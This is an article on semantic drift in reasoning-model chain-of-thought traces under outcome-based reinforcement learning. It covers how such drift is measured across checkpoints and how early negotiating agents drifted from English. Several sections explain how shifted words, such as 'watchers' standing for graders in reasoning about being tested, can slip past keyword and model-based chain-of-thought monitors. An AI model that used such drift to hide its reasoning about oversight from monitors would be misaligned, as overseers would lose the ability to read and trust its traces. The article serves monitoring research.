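# Changes in the meaning of reasoning words when language models are trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning

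## What it means for a word in a reasoning trace to change meaning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace is mostly ordinary language, and people who want to know why a model did something often start by reading it. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct answers, and during that training a word in the trace can change meaning. This is called semantic drift.

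Early in training, a model playing a text adventure might write, "The watchers on the wall have seen the torch, so I should go round by the river," where "watchers" means characters in the story. Much later, the same model might write while working on a spreadsheet, "The watchers may compare the two files, so I should leave the totals alone." Nobody in the task goes by that name, and the word now refers to whoever grades or oversees the model, whom the prompt doesn't describe. Both sentences are good English, but a reader who knew only the first use would probably misread the second. The sentences are only illustrations, but OpenAI's Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) describe a shift of this kind in the training of the company's o3 model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.

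### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use what it has already written as notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes the trace as working memory. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it emits a token, so any longer line of reasoning has to pass through the text. A word in the trace may therefore have a function in the model's reasoning that need not match what the word means to English speakers.

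Developers build such models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. Mid-training continues on 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question-answering material, to which the team added reasoning traces. A further stage accustoms the model to long documents and produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce example traces and answers, preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning comes last. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages for a newer open model. The boundaries between stages are partly convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining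 Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

Developers also skip or repeat stages. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, and R1, which alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues offer their own "Zero" variant for researchers who want to see what reinforcement learning does to a base model.

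Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) treats text sampled from successive checkpoints as a dated corpus, much as a historical linguist treats documents from successive centuries. If a word has an odd use at the end of reinforcement learning, the model may have picked it up from reasoning traces in mid-training. Researchers can rule that out only by examining a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.

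### What an outcome-based reward scores

In pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict example text. If it predicts "watchers" where the examples have "graders", training corrects it. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model has no example trace to match, so it writes its own and is rewarded based on the final result.

In DeepSeek's procedure for training R1-Zero, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution or, for code, runs tests. If four of the 16 are correct, those four score 1 and the rest score 0. The training algorithm, called GRPO, subtracts the group's average score (here 0.25) from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (about 0.43). Each correct response gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the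 responses with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. The value applies to the whole response, including the reasoning trace. If three of the four correct responses happened to use a word in an odd way, that use becomes more likely along with everything around it, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

R1-Zero also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers. The text between the markers did not affect the score. In DeepSeek's words, the reward worked "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes this freedom mathematically. Its subject, language drift, is any movement away from ordinary human usage, including changes in word meaning.

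Most real training runs put some pressure on the trace. R1-Zero's objective included a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The penalty covered the trace as well as the answer, but it constrained the model only loosely, because its weight was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Korbak and colleagues add that a reward for answers that look good can affect the trace indirectly, because the same weights produce the answer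 and the trace.

### Meaning as something a reader can observe

Researchers can study semantic drift without settling whether a language model means anything by its words, if they define meaning by two things that show in the text. The first is reference, which is what the word points to in its sentence, as a careful reader would judge from the context. The second is evidential value, which is what a reader can infer from the word's presence about the state of the work or the model's next move.

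A change in a word's meaning is a change in how the word is used over many traces. If a model once writes "the tenant" where it should write "the landlord", it has made a mistake. If it does so in most traces at a late checkpoint but hardly ever did at an early one, the word's meaning has changed. Usually the old meaning remains in use alongside the new one, so the change can be measured by sense share, the fraction of a word's occurrences that carry a given meaning. Suppose a reader checks 200 occurrences of "watchers" at each of two checkpoints and finds that 10 refer to a grader at the first and 120 at the second. The share of the grader sense has risen from 5% to 60%. At the later checkpoint the word is ambiguous, and the reader has to work out each occurrence from its context.

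This definition leaves aside faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects the model's internal process. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet interpret the internal computation well enough as a process of reasoning. But anyone with the traces can study what a word refers to in the text and what tends to come before and after it.

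### Five changes that can happen separately

People who report that a model's language has "changed" may mean any of several things. Consider a hypothetical model that solves arithmetic problems step by step and sometimes writes "Check:" and redoes a sum. Comparing an early checkpoint of this model with a late one helps to separate these meanings.

A word's frequency can change without its meaning changing. The late model writes "Check:" four times as often because it has started taking rough shortcuts and makes four times as many mistakes. The word still means the same thing, because at both checkpoints it follows 60% of mistakes and never follows a correct step, and the model redoes the sum each time.

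A word's form can change while its use stays the same. The late model drops the capital and colon from "Check:" and writes "check 7 × 8 is 56", in the same places and for the same purpose. A script that searched only for "Check:" would miss the new form, and the word would seem to have disappeared. Kou and colleagues, who study the word "wait", match every spelling variant before they count. They also keep separate indices for changes in form, such as the share of occurrences in the standard spelling and the share that continue a chain ("wait, wait").

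A word's reference can change while its spelling and frequency stay the same. At the early checkpoint, the model writes "Check: 7 × 8 is 56", where "Check" refers to the model's own rechecking of the arithmetic. At the late checkpoint, it writes "Check: it rejects 54, so put 56", where "Check" refers to the program that will mark the answer. The word still appears after the same mistakes, so someone using it to detect errors would catch just as many. But someone who read the late sentence in the old sense would wrongly think the model was rechecking its arithmetic.

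*Evidential value.* A word's evidential value can change while its reference, spelling and frequency stay the same. Suppose an early and a late model each produce 100 steps, 25 of them wrong. Both write "Check:" 20 times and redo the sum each time. The early model writes it after 15 wrong steps and 5 right ones, and the late model after 5 wrong steps and 15 right ones. In the terms Kou and colleagues borrow from signal detection, the hit rate (how often the word follows an error) has fallen from 60% to 20%, and the false-alarm rate (how often it follows a correct step) has risen from about 7% to 20%. Because the two rates are now equal, the word no longer gives any information about whether the last step was wrong.

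*Legibility.* The text around a word can become hard to read while the word keeps its function. The late model writes "tot 54 no. Check: 7·8 56 ok, crry 5, nxt tens", where "Check:" does what it did before. Emmons and colleagues define legibility as whether a person with the same language abilities as the user can follow the reasoning, and they have a language model grade it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Their scale does not measure whether the reasoning is correct, and it depends on the reader, so a clear trace in Chinese gets 0 if the prompt was in English. A trace can also score high when a word's reference has shifted, as in the "watchers" example, where every sentence could earn a 4.

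In human languages, several of these changes often occur together. English "going to" began as a phrase about travel, became a marker of the future, and in speech has shortened to "gonna". Linguists call the process of becoming a grammatical marker grammaticalization, and Kou and colleagues took their indices from the study of it. The same changes may not occur together in a model under training, so a researcher who has measured one of them cannot assume the rest.

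### Degenerate looping

Degenerate looping, a failure in which a reasoning model repeats a word or phrase many times without adding anything new, is easy to confuse with a change in vocabulary. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if some run of 30 consecutive tokens appears in it at least 20 times, which a short script can check. They trace the problem back to the "neural text degeneration" that researchers described in language models well before reasoning models existed. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) separates numerical loops from statement loops and describes both as self-reinforcing, since repeating text makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

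The threshold is a convention, and counting identical runs can miss some repetition. Pipis and colleagues describe a trace in which the model first derived the same fact over and over, and only later got stuck repeating one statement. Counting identical runs detects the repeated statement but can miss the earlier derivations.

Readers can easily spot a looping trace, and a program can discard it without interpreting the text. A trace in which "watchers" has changed its reference passes the same test and reads as fluent prose, so it can mislead an unsuspecting reader. Looping also distorts measurements of drift. One response that repeats "check" 500 times can outnumber a few hundred ordinary uses, and most of the repetitions refer to nothing in particular. A researcher who pooled them with the rest could wrongly report that the word had become frequent and lost its meaning, when only a single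 trace had looped. Sullivan and Koller similarly exclude models that learned to emit the same token repeatedly and consider only new usage that is internally coherent.

### The concern for monitoring

Korbak and colleagues explain why this matters outside linguistics. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags suspicious passages, so that developers can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. The case for such monitors is that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks and tends to do so on easier ones too.

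Neither observation guarantees that anyone can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model might use tokens with "completely different meanings", which would defeat most attempts at monitoring. They answer that pretraining leaves a strong tendency to use language roughly as people do. They add that this tendency could weaken with much more outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which much less of the pressure on the text comes from human writing or human judgement. The disagreement is therefore about how well the tendency survives later training that does little to maintain it, and only evidence from checkpoints can settle that.

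People would notice a trace that nobody can decode, but a shift in the meaning of a few words is harder to spot. Suppose a company tries to detect when its model is reasoning about being tested by searching the trace for "test", "evaluation" and "grader". The search will miss this reasoning if the model has come to say "watchers" instead. A more capable monitor, such as a language model that reads whole sentences, may still mistake the watchers for characters if the task is a game.

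OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In both of these cases, the monitor predicts worse even though the trace is readable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. It expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. That forecast relies on two proxies for monitorability, which OpenAI's researchers call imperfect: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how far it can control what its trace contains. A word could change what it refers to without changing either measure.

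The owner of a monitor should respond differently to each kind of change. If a word's form has changed, the owner can add the new spellings to the monitor's list. If its evidential value has changed, the owner needs to recalibrate the alarm on the checkpoint in use. A change of reference takes more work, because someone has to read the occurrences in context and judge what each one refers to.

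## How a change of meaning is measured across training checkpoints

"Broadcast" once referred to scattering seed, and in the twentieth century it came to refer to radio and television. Historical linguists trace such a change by comparing sentences from different decades that contain the word. Researchers can compare text from successive training checkpoints in the same way, with the advantage that they can have every checkpoint write about the same problems as often as they like.

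The procedure has six steps:

1. Give every checkpoint the same prompts, with the same decoding settings.
2. Collect every occurrence of the word, together with the text around it.
3. Represent each occurrence, either as a vector (a list of numbers) or as a sense label.
4. Compare the occurrences from two checkpoints with a measure of distance.
5. Subtract the noise floor, which is the difference the same measure gives between two samples from one checkpoint.
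6. Put an interval around the result by resampling the problems.

### Sampling the text

Kou and colleagues followed this procedure for the word "wait". In their main series, a reinforcement learning run that starts from the Olmo 3 base model, they gave nine checkpoints the same 500 mathematics problems and sampled two responses per problem from each checkpoint, for a total of 9,000 traces. They kept the prompt template, length limit and temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is) the same throughout.

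The final checkpoint wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. The same change in temperature only moved the base model's rate from 4.9 to 5.1. Because the effect of temperature depends on the checkpoint, a constant correction couldn't fix a comparison between two checkpoints sampled at different temperatures.

Before collecting occurrences of the word, the researcher should set aside traces that loop, and report results with and without them. The researcher should search for the word in plain text, since a model's tokenizer may encode "Wait," and "wait" as different tokens. It also helps to keep the whole trace with each occurrence, rather than the short window of text that linguists often keep. In a trace of several thousand tokens, the sentence that shows who "the watchers" are may be far from a later use of the term.

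### Choosing which words to examine

One way to find candidates is to rank words by how much more often they occur in the traces than in ordinary web text. This ranking is good at finding odd words, but it misses ordinary words whose meaning has shifted. If "watchers" occurs twice per million words on the web and 200 times per million in the traces, it is 100 times as common in the traces and goes to the top of the list. Suppose "check" occurs 300 times per million on the web and 900 times per million in the traces. A ratio of 3 is unremarkable for a model that does arithmetic, so "check" would be far down the list even if half of its uses had come to refer to the grading program.

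Comparing frequencies between two checkpoints has the same limitation. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on safeguards for self-improving systems, defines "lexical drift" as a distance between two sets of token frequencies. That distance stays at zero if every word keeps its frequency, even if the meanings change.

The paper also defines "semantic drift", but as a distance between whole responses. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) uses the term similarly, for how much a model's explanation of its code changes when the prompt changes. More than half of the explanations that changed by 0.30 or more, enough to sound noticeably different, came with code that still passed the original tests. A distance between whole texts therefore responds to rewording in general, so a researcher studying one word needs measures that use only that word's occurrences.

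### One vector for each word

The older measures give each word one vector per period. The vector summarises which other words tend to occur nearby, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) computed such vectors for each decade in English, German, French and Chinese.

Vectors from separate decades are not directly comparable. Training fixes the distances between words but leaves the direction of the axes to chance, so two decades may agree perfectly and still have different coordinates. Hamilton and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation that brings one decade's vectors as close as possible to the next decade's:

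$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Q W^{(t)} - W^{(t+1)} \rVert_F$$

Here $W^{(t)}$ holds one column for each word in decade $t$, $Q$ is any rotation or reflection, and the double bars stand for the total mismatch over all words. After the rotation, a word's change is the cosine distance between its two vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

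Hamilton and colleagues used each of their methods to list the ten English words that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged that seven of the words on the best method's list had really changed meaning, but only one on the worst method's list. Some of the false alarms, such as "special" and "cover", came from advertisements on the covers of novels. "Male" was a borderline case because its neighbours had changed but its meaning had not, as people had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality.

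Reasoning traces add two difficulties. First, there is often little text to work with. Hamilton and colleagues' smallest corpus had 410 million tokens, and their best method did markedly worse on it than on larger ones. The samples that Kou and colleagues report for single models often contain only a few million tokens. Second, the rotation works only if most words have kept their meanings, which *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) states as an assumption of its own alignment method. Reinforcement learning can change the whole style of a trace. The rotation would then absorb some of the shared movement, and words that had not changed could appear to have moved.

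A single vector also averages a word's senses. If "watchers" refers to story characters in some sentences and to graders in others, its vector lies somewhere between the two.

### One vector for each use

Newer methods use an encoder, a language model such as BERT that takes a sentence and produces a separate vector for each word. In *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations*, Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández (2020) ran BERT over about 1.3 million uses of 99 English words from a century of text. Because the same encoder processes the text from every period, the vectors share axes and need no rotation.

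Two distances are common. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the vectors of a word's uses at the early checkpoint, $y_1, \dots, y_M$ those at the late one, and $d$ the cosine distance. Average pairwise distance (APD) compares every early use with every late use:

$$\mathrm{APD} = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} d(x_i, y_j)$$

Prototype distance (PRT) averages the uses first and compares the two averages:

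$$\mathrm{PRT} = d(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$$

*Do Not Fire the Linguist* (2022) uses this version. Some papers use the inverse of the cosine similarity instead, which gives the same ranking as long as the similarities are positive.

A toy case shows how APD and PRT differ. All story uses of "watchers" have one vector, all grader uses have another, and the two vectors are at right angles. The story sense accounts for 90% of uses at the early checkpoint and 30% at the late one. An early and a late use picked at random share a sense with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so APD is 0.66. The averaged vectors give a PRT of 0.51. If a second word splits evenly between two such senses at both checkpoints, its meaning has not changed and its PRT is correctly 0, but its APD is 0.5.

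APD therefore measures how varied a word's uses are as well as how much its meaning changes. The researcher can correct for this by also computing APD within each checkpoint and subtracting the average of the two values. For "watchers" these values are 0.18 and 0.42, so subtracting their average of 0.30 leaves a change of 0.36. For the evenly split word, the corrected change is zero. PRT can instead understate a change if a word gains two new senses on opposite sides of the old one, because the word's average vector may hardly move.

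Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020), in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, used rank correlation to measure how well these distances agree with human judgement. Their data came from *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), a competition in which 33 teams tried to detect changes of meaning that people had already rated in English, German, Latin and Swedish. With Kutuzov and Giulianelli's best encoder, APD did better on English (0.61, against 0.25 for PRT) and PRT did better on German (0.74, against 0.56 for APD), a reversal for which they had no plausible explanation. Picking the best combination for each language gave an average of 0.62, but they could do that only because they had seen the human scores. Their official entry had averaged 0.37.

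With correlations like these, a researcher can use the distances to decide which words to examine first, but a large distance alone is weak evidence that a word's meaning has changed.

### Encoders that learned from human text

BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, where "watchers" are people who watch. In "The watchers may compare the two files", it may give the word a vector close to those of "guards" and "onlookers", and so understate the change in meaning. It may also overstate the change if traces from late checkpoints drop articles and punctuation, because the unfamiliar sentences may shift the vectors of all words.

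BERT matched human scores better after Kutuzov and Giulianelli trained it further on the unfamiliar historical texts they were comparing. Its average correlation with those scores rose from 0.28 to 0.37 for PRT and from 0.24 to 0.36 for APD. Part of the gain may come from formatting, since the test texts contained only dictionary forms of words. Still, the gain suggests that someone studying traces should first train the encoder on traces pooled from all the checkpoints.

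The same encoder should produce the word vectors for text from every checkpoint. Kutuzov and Giulianelli also tried using two encoders, one trained on the earlier texts and the other made by training the first further on the later texts. PRT then correlated at only 0.11 with the human scores, compared with 0.37 for a single encoder trained on both sets together. The checkpoints under study should not supply the vectors for their own text either, because the measurement would then mix changes in how they encode words with changes in how they use them.

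The researcher can check the encoder by comparing its similarity scores for some pairs of uses with people's ratings of the same pairs. Giulianelli and colleagues did this for 3,285 pairs. BERT's scores correlated significantly with the human ratings for 10 of 16 words, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.45.

### Comparing the shares of senses

If each use has a sense, the researcher can compare the shares directly. The usual measure is Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It relies on entropy, $H$, which expresses in bits how uncertain someone would be about the sense of a randomly chosen use:

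$$H(P) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For early shares $P$ and late shares $Q$, the divergence is the entropy of the averaged shares minus the average of the two entropies:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(P) + H(Q)\right)$$

In the "watchers" example, the two senses have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 early in training and 0.3 and 0.7 late. The entropy is 0.469 bits early and 0.881 bits late, with a mean of 0.675. Averaging the early and late shares gives 0.6 and 0.4, which have an entropy of 0.971 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.971 − 0.675, or about 0.296 bits. It ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the two checkpoints have no sense in common.

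Giulianelli and colleagues, and later Kutuzov and Giulianelli, misprint the formula with a minus sign between $H(P)$ and $H(Q)$, which would give identical shares a divergence above zero. Papers differ in whether they report the divergence or its square root. *A Wind of Change* (2019) reports the square root under the same abbreviation, and on that scale the example scores 0.54.

A divergence does not show whether a word has gained a sense or only shifted between old ones. Schlechtweg and colleagues score the two separately. In their example, "cell" has 12 uses for a chamber, 18 in biology and none for a phone in the first period. In the second period, the counts are 4 for a chamber, 11 in biology and 18 for a phone. The phone sense is new, so the word counts as changed on a yes-or-no test. The decline of the chamber sense counts only on the graded scale. They also set minimum counts for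 the yes-or-no test so that one stray or mislabelled use is not counted as a new sense.

Giulianelli and colleagues identified word senses automatically by grouping similar vectors into clusters. Their program used at least two and at most ten clusters for each word, so it had to split even a word with a single sense. They found that clusters could also reflect grammatical function, or literal and figurative use. A divergence between clusters therefore shows a change in how a model uses a word, but someone still has to read examples to find out whether the meaning changed.

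A search found one study, by Kou and colleagues, that applies these measures to words in reasoning traces. They clustered the uses of "wait" in a series of Olmo 3 checkpoints and reported a divergence of 0.05 between the base model and the end of reinforcement learning, compared with a noise floor of 0.002. In another Olmo 3 series, where reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, the divergence stayed at the noise floor.

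### Labelling senses by hand or with a model

People can also assign the senses without definitions. Schlechtweg and colleagues drew 100 uses of each word from each period and mixed them. Annotators saw two uses at a time and rated them from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings). Two hundred uses make 19,900 possible pairs, so the team selected informative pairs in rounds and needed about 800 per English word. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) calls this kind of pair rating a widely adopted protocol.

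A program then sorts the uses into groups. It subtracts 2.5 from each rating, so that ratings of 3 and 4 become positive and ratings of 1 and 2 negative, and looks for the grouping with the lowest total penalty. For example, putting two uses rated 4 in different groups adds a penalty of 1.5, and putting two uses rated 2 in the same group adds 0.5. Each group counts as a sense. One careless rating has little effect because the other ratings outweigh it. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.58 for Swedish to 0.69 for English, where 1 is perfect agreement.

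Latin has no native speakers, and the annotators found it hard to compare two Latin passages, so they compared each use with dictionary definitions instead. Nobody is a native speaker of a late checkpoint's prose either, so this method may suit it better than rating pairs of uses. A researcher would write candidate definitions for "watchers", such as "characters in the story" and "whoever grades the output", add an option for unclear cases, and hide from the annotators which checkpoint each use came from. The drawback is that annotators can't choose a sense missing from the list, whereas rating pairs can reveal one.

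A language model can label far more uses than people can, but its mistakes may differ between checkpoints. Suppose the true share of the grader sense is 5% at both an early and a late checkpoint, and the labelling model recognises 90% of true grader uses at each. At the early checkpoint, it wrongly applies the label to 2% of the other uses. At the late checkpoint, where the traces are terser, it wrongly applies the label to 20% of them. The measured share then rises from about 6% to about 24%, although the true share has not changed. Kou and colleagues found a model judge unreliable on a related task and warn against this kind of error.

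The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each checkpoint. If $h$ is the labelling model's rate of correct detections at a checkpoint, $f$ its rate of false ones and $m$ the measured share, the true share is

$$s = \frac{m - f}{h - f}$$

In the example this gives 5% at both checkpoints. It works only if people estimate $h$ and $f$ separately for each checkpoint.

### Noise and intervals

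Two samples from the same checkpoint rarely match exactly, and any chance difference raises their Jensen-Shannon divergence above zero, since it can't be negative. With ten clusters, the divergence averages about 0.03 bits for samples of 100 uses each and about 0.003 bits for samples of 1,000. Researchers should therefore compare equal numbers of uses and estimate the noise floor from samples of that size.

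Kou and colleagues' floor is the divergence between two halves of the base model's uses. Subtracting it from their result for "wait" leaves about 0.048. Splitting by problem is safest because uses from the same trace then stay in the same half. Otherwise the halves resemble each other too closely and the floor comes out too low.

The same dependence widens confidence intervals. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 uses of a word, 20 from each of 50 problems, and 45% of them have the grader sense. If the uses were independent, the interval would be about 3 percentage points either way. But if uses from the same problem tend to share a sense, with a correlation of, say, 0.5, the 1,000 uses carry about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the interval grows to 10 points either way.

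Kou and colleagues deal with this by resampling problems. In each of 2,000 rounds, they draw problems at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set. They then recompute the measure at every checkpoint from the traces for those problems. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Since each round uses the same problems for every checkpoint, an unusually hard selection affects all the checkpoints together and isn't mistaken for a change between them.

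Such intervals can be wide. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) applies a drift score to the vocabulary of online communities and reports a mean drift of 1.53 for "double-standard", with an interval from 1.00 to 2.02.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Kou and colleagues point out that each public series they studied comes from a single run. Sampling more text from that run's checkpoints would narrow the intervals, but meanings might still drift differently in a second run with a different random seed.

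### Separating a change of meaning from a change of setting

The most serious confound is that a word's uses can shift to different settings while its meaning in each setting stays the same. Hamilton and colleagues encountered this with "male".

Suppose that at both an early and a late checkpoint, "watchers" refers to an overseer in 10% of its uses when the prompt is ordinary and in 60% when the prompt looks like a test. At the early checkpoint, 80% of the word's uses come from ordinary prompts and 20% from test-like ones, so the overall share of the overseer sense is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. At the late checkpoint, 30% come from ordinary prompts and 70% from test-like ones, so the overall share is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%. The overall share more than doubles even though the rate for each kind of prompt stays the same, so a reader who knew the kind of prompt would interpret each use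 as before.

Fixed prompts do not prevent this, because the weights depend on how often the word occurs in responses to each kind of prompt. Suppose the early checkpoint writes "watchers" 800 times in response to the ordinary prompts and 200 times in response to the test-like ones, while the late checkpoint writes it 600 and 1,400 times. That produces the shift from 80/20 to 30/70.

The two effects can be separated with a little algebra. Let $w_g$ be the fraction of the word's uses that fall in setting $g$ and $s_g$ the share of the overseer sense within that setting, with a prime for the late checkpoint. The overall share is the sum of $w_g s_g$ over the settings, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

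$$\Delta S = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,\frac{s_g + s'_g}{2} \;+\; \sum_g (s'_g - s_g)\,\frac{w_g + w'_g}{2}$$

The first sum is the effect of setting and the second is the effect of meaning. In the example, the effect of setting is −0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 25 percentage points, and the effect of meaning is zero.

If the meaning had also shifted, so that the late shares were 20% in ordinary prompts and 70% in test-like ones, the overall share would have risen by 35 points, from 20% to 55%. The formula would assign 25 of those points to setting and 10 to meaning.

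A distance measure applied to the pooled uses can't make this distinction. The rise from 20% to 45% gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.05 bits, the same as Kou and colleagues report for "wait". Their prompts in that series were all mathematics problems, so the kind of task could not have shifted much. But the word may have moved to different places within the traces, and the divergence alone doesn't show whether it did.

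The result depends on how the researcher defines the settings. If they are very coarse, a change of topic looks like a change of meaning, and if they are very fine, every unusual sentence becomes its own setting and no meaning ever seems to change. The researcher should define the settings from the prompts, before reading any traces. If the word never occurred in a setting at the early checkpoint, it has no early share there, so the formula can't be applied to that setting. The researcher should report the word's later uses in that setting separately.

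An effect of setting still matters in practice, because someone who reads traces without the prompts will see the overseer sense more than twice as often as before. Giving that reader the prompts solves the problem, but after a true change of meaning, they would have to learn the new use.

### Substitution tests

The measures so far depend on an outside reader's interpretation of the text. A substitution test checks a proposed meaning against how the model continues the text. In a trace such as "The watchers may compare the two files, so", the researcher replaces "watchers" with the proposed meaning, "graders", samples many continuations, and compares them with continuations of the original.

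Suppose the model leaves the totals alone in 90% of continuations after the original word "watchers", 88% after the gloss "graders" and 55% after the gloss "guards". Of the two glosses, only "graders" preserves the model's behaviour. Repeated continuations of the unaltered trace show how much the percentage varies by chance. For a finer comparison, the researcher can compute the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities after the original word and after the gloss.

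As a control, the researcher should also substitute a familiar synonym in sentences where the meaning isn't in doubt, because any unexpected word may disturb a model. Deleting the word is another useful control, because if the model behaves the same without it, the test can't distinguish a good gloss from a bad one. Final answers are a less sensitive measure than continuations, because a model can often reach the same answer by another route.

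In a related experiment, Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait,", "Hold on," or the neutral word "Next," at places where the model had finished a correct step and carried on. According to a model judge, the final checkpoint revised the correct step 15 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next,", compared with 7 points for the base model. An automatic search for changed values found no such difference, but another model reviewed 50 of the changes flagged by the search and confirmed only five. The judge also agreed poorly with human labels. The experiment was therefore inconclusive, because a substitution test depends on reliable scoring of the continuations.

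A gloss that passes the test establishes what the word refers to in those sentences, but not whether the word is good evidence of what the model is doing. Researchers can test that by planting an error in the model's reasoning and checking whether the word follows, or by asking a reader to predict the model's next step from the word.

### Comparing checkpoints from the inside

Researchers can also look for changes in the model's internal activity that accompanies a word. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something people can name, such as a line break or a mention of a date.

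*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how to follow features through training. A single dictionary, which stays fixed, encodes the activations of every checkpoint. If $\bar{a}_f(t)$ is the average activation of feature $f$ over a set of examples at step $t$, its drift by the final step $T$ is

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

A positive value means that reinforcement learning amplified the feature.

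To study one word, a feature's activation needs to be averaged over that word's occurrences rather than over all tokens. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on every "check" and 0 elsewhere, and "check" goes from 1% of tokens at the early checkpoint to 4% at the late one. The average over all tokens rises from 0.02 to 0.08, although the feature responds to each "check" as before. The average over occurrences of "check" is 2 at both checkpoints. Running both checkpoints on the same sentences also helps. If "watchers" then activates a feature for examiners at the late checkpoint but not at the early one, the difference can't come from the text.

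A fixed dictionary may have no feature for a concept that appears only later in training. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from two checkpoints, whose features can be shared by both or specific to one. It is a model diffing method, meaning that it looks for differences between related models. A feature that seems specific to one checkpoint can still be an artefact of how the dictionary was fitted, so researchers have to test it separately.

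Kou and colleagues cite model-diffing work by Venhoff and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on reasoning traces adds new ones. If that holds generally, a dictionary fitted just before reinforcement learning would cover most of the mechanisms the model uses afterwards.

Comparing a model's internal features across checkpoints still requires someone to interpret text. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* interprets features from the tokens and prompts on which they are most active. If a late checkpoint uses "watchers" in a new sense, someone has to read those passages and work out what the word refers to before naming the feature.

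## English words that shifted meaning in reward-trained agents before reasoning models

Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups trained pairs of small neural networks, called agents, to solve tasks by sending messages in English. The agents first learned English from human text. Further training then rewarded them when the pair completed its task, whether or not a person could understand the messages. Some English words took on new meanings, which the researchers could often identify because each task fixed what a message had to convey.

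### Negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two agents negotiated how to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values, totalling 10 points, for the items, and its reward was the value of what it received. If the two reported different deals, both scored zero. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other.

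When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the agents' language moved away from human English. They therefore froze one agent and trained only the other, giving it one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. This kept the trained agent's English close to human usage. Its perplexity on human messages, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Part of that rise may reflect different bargaining choices.

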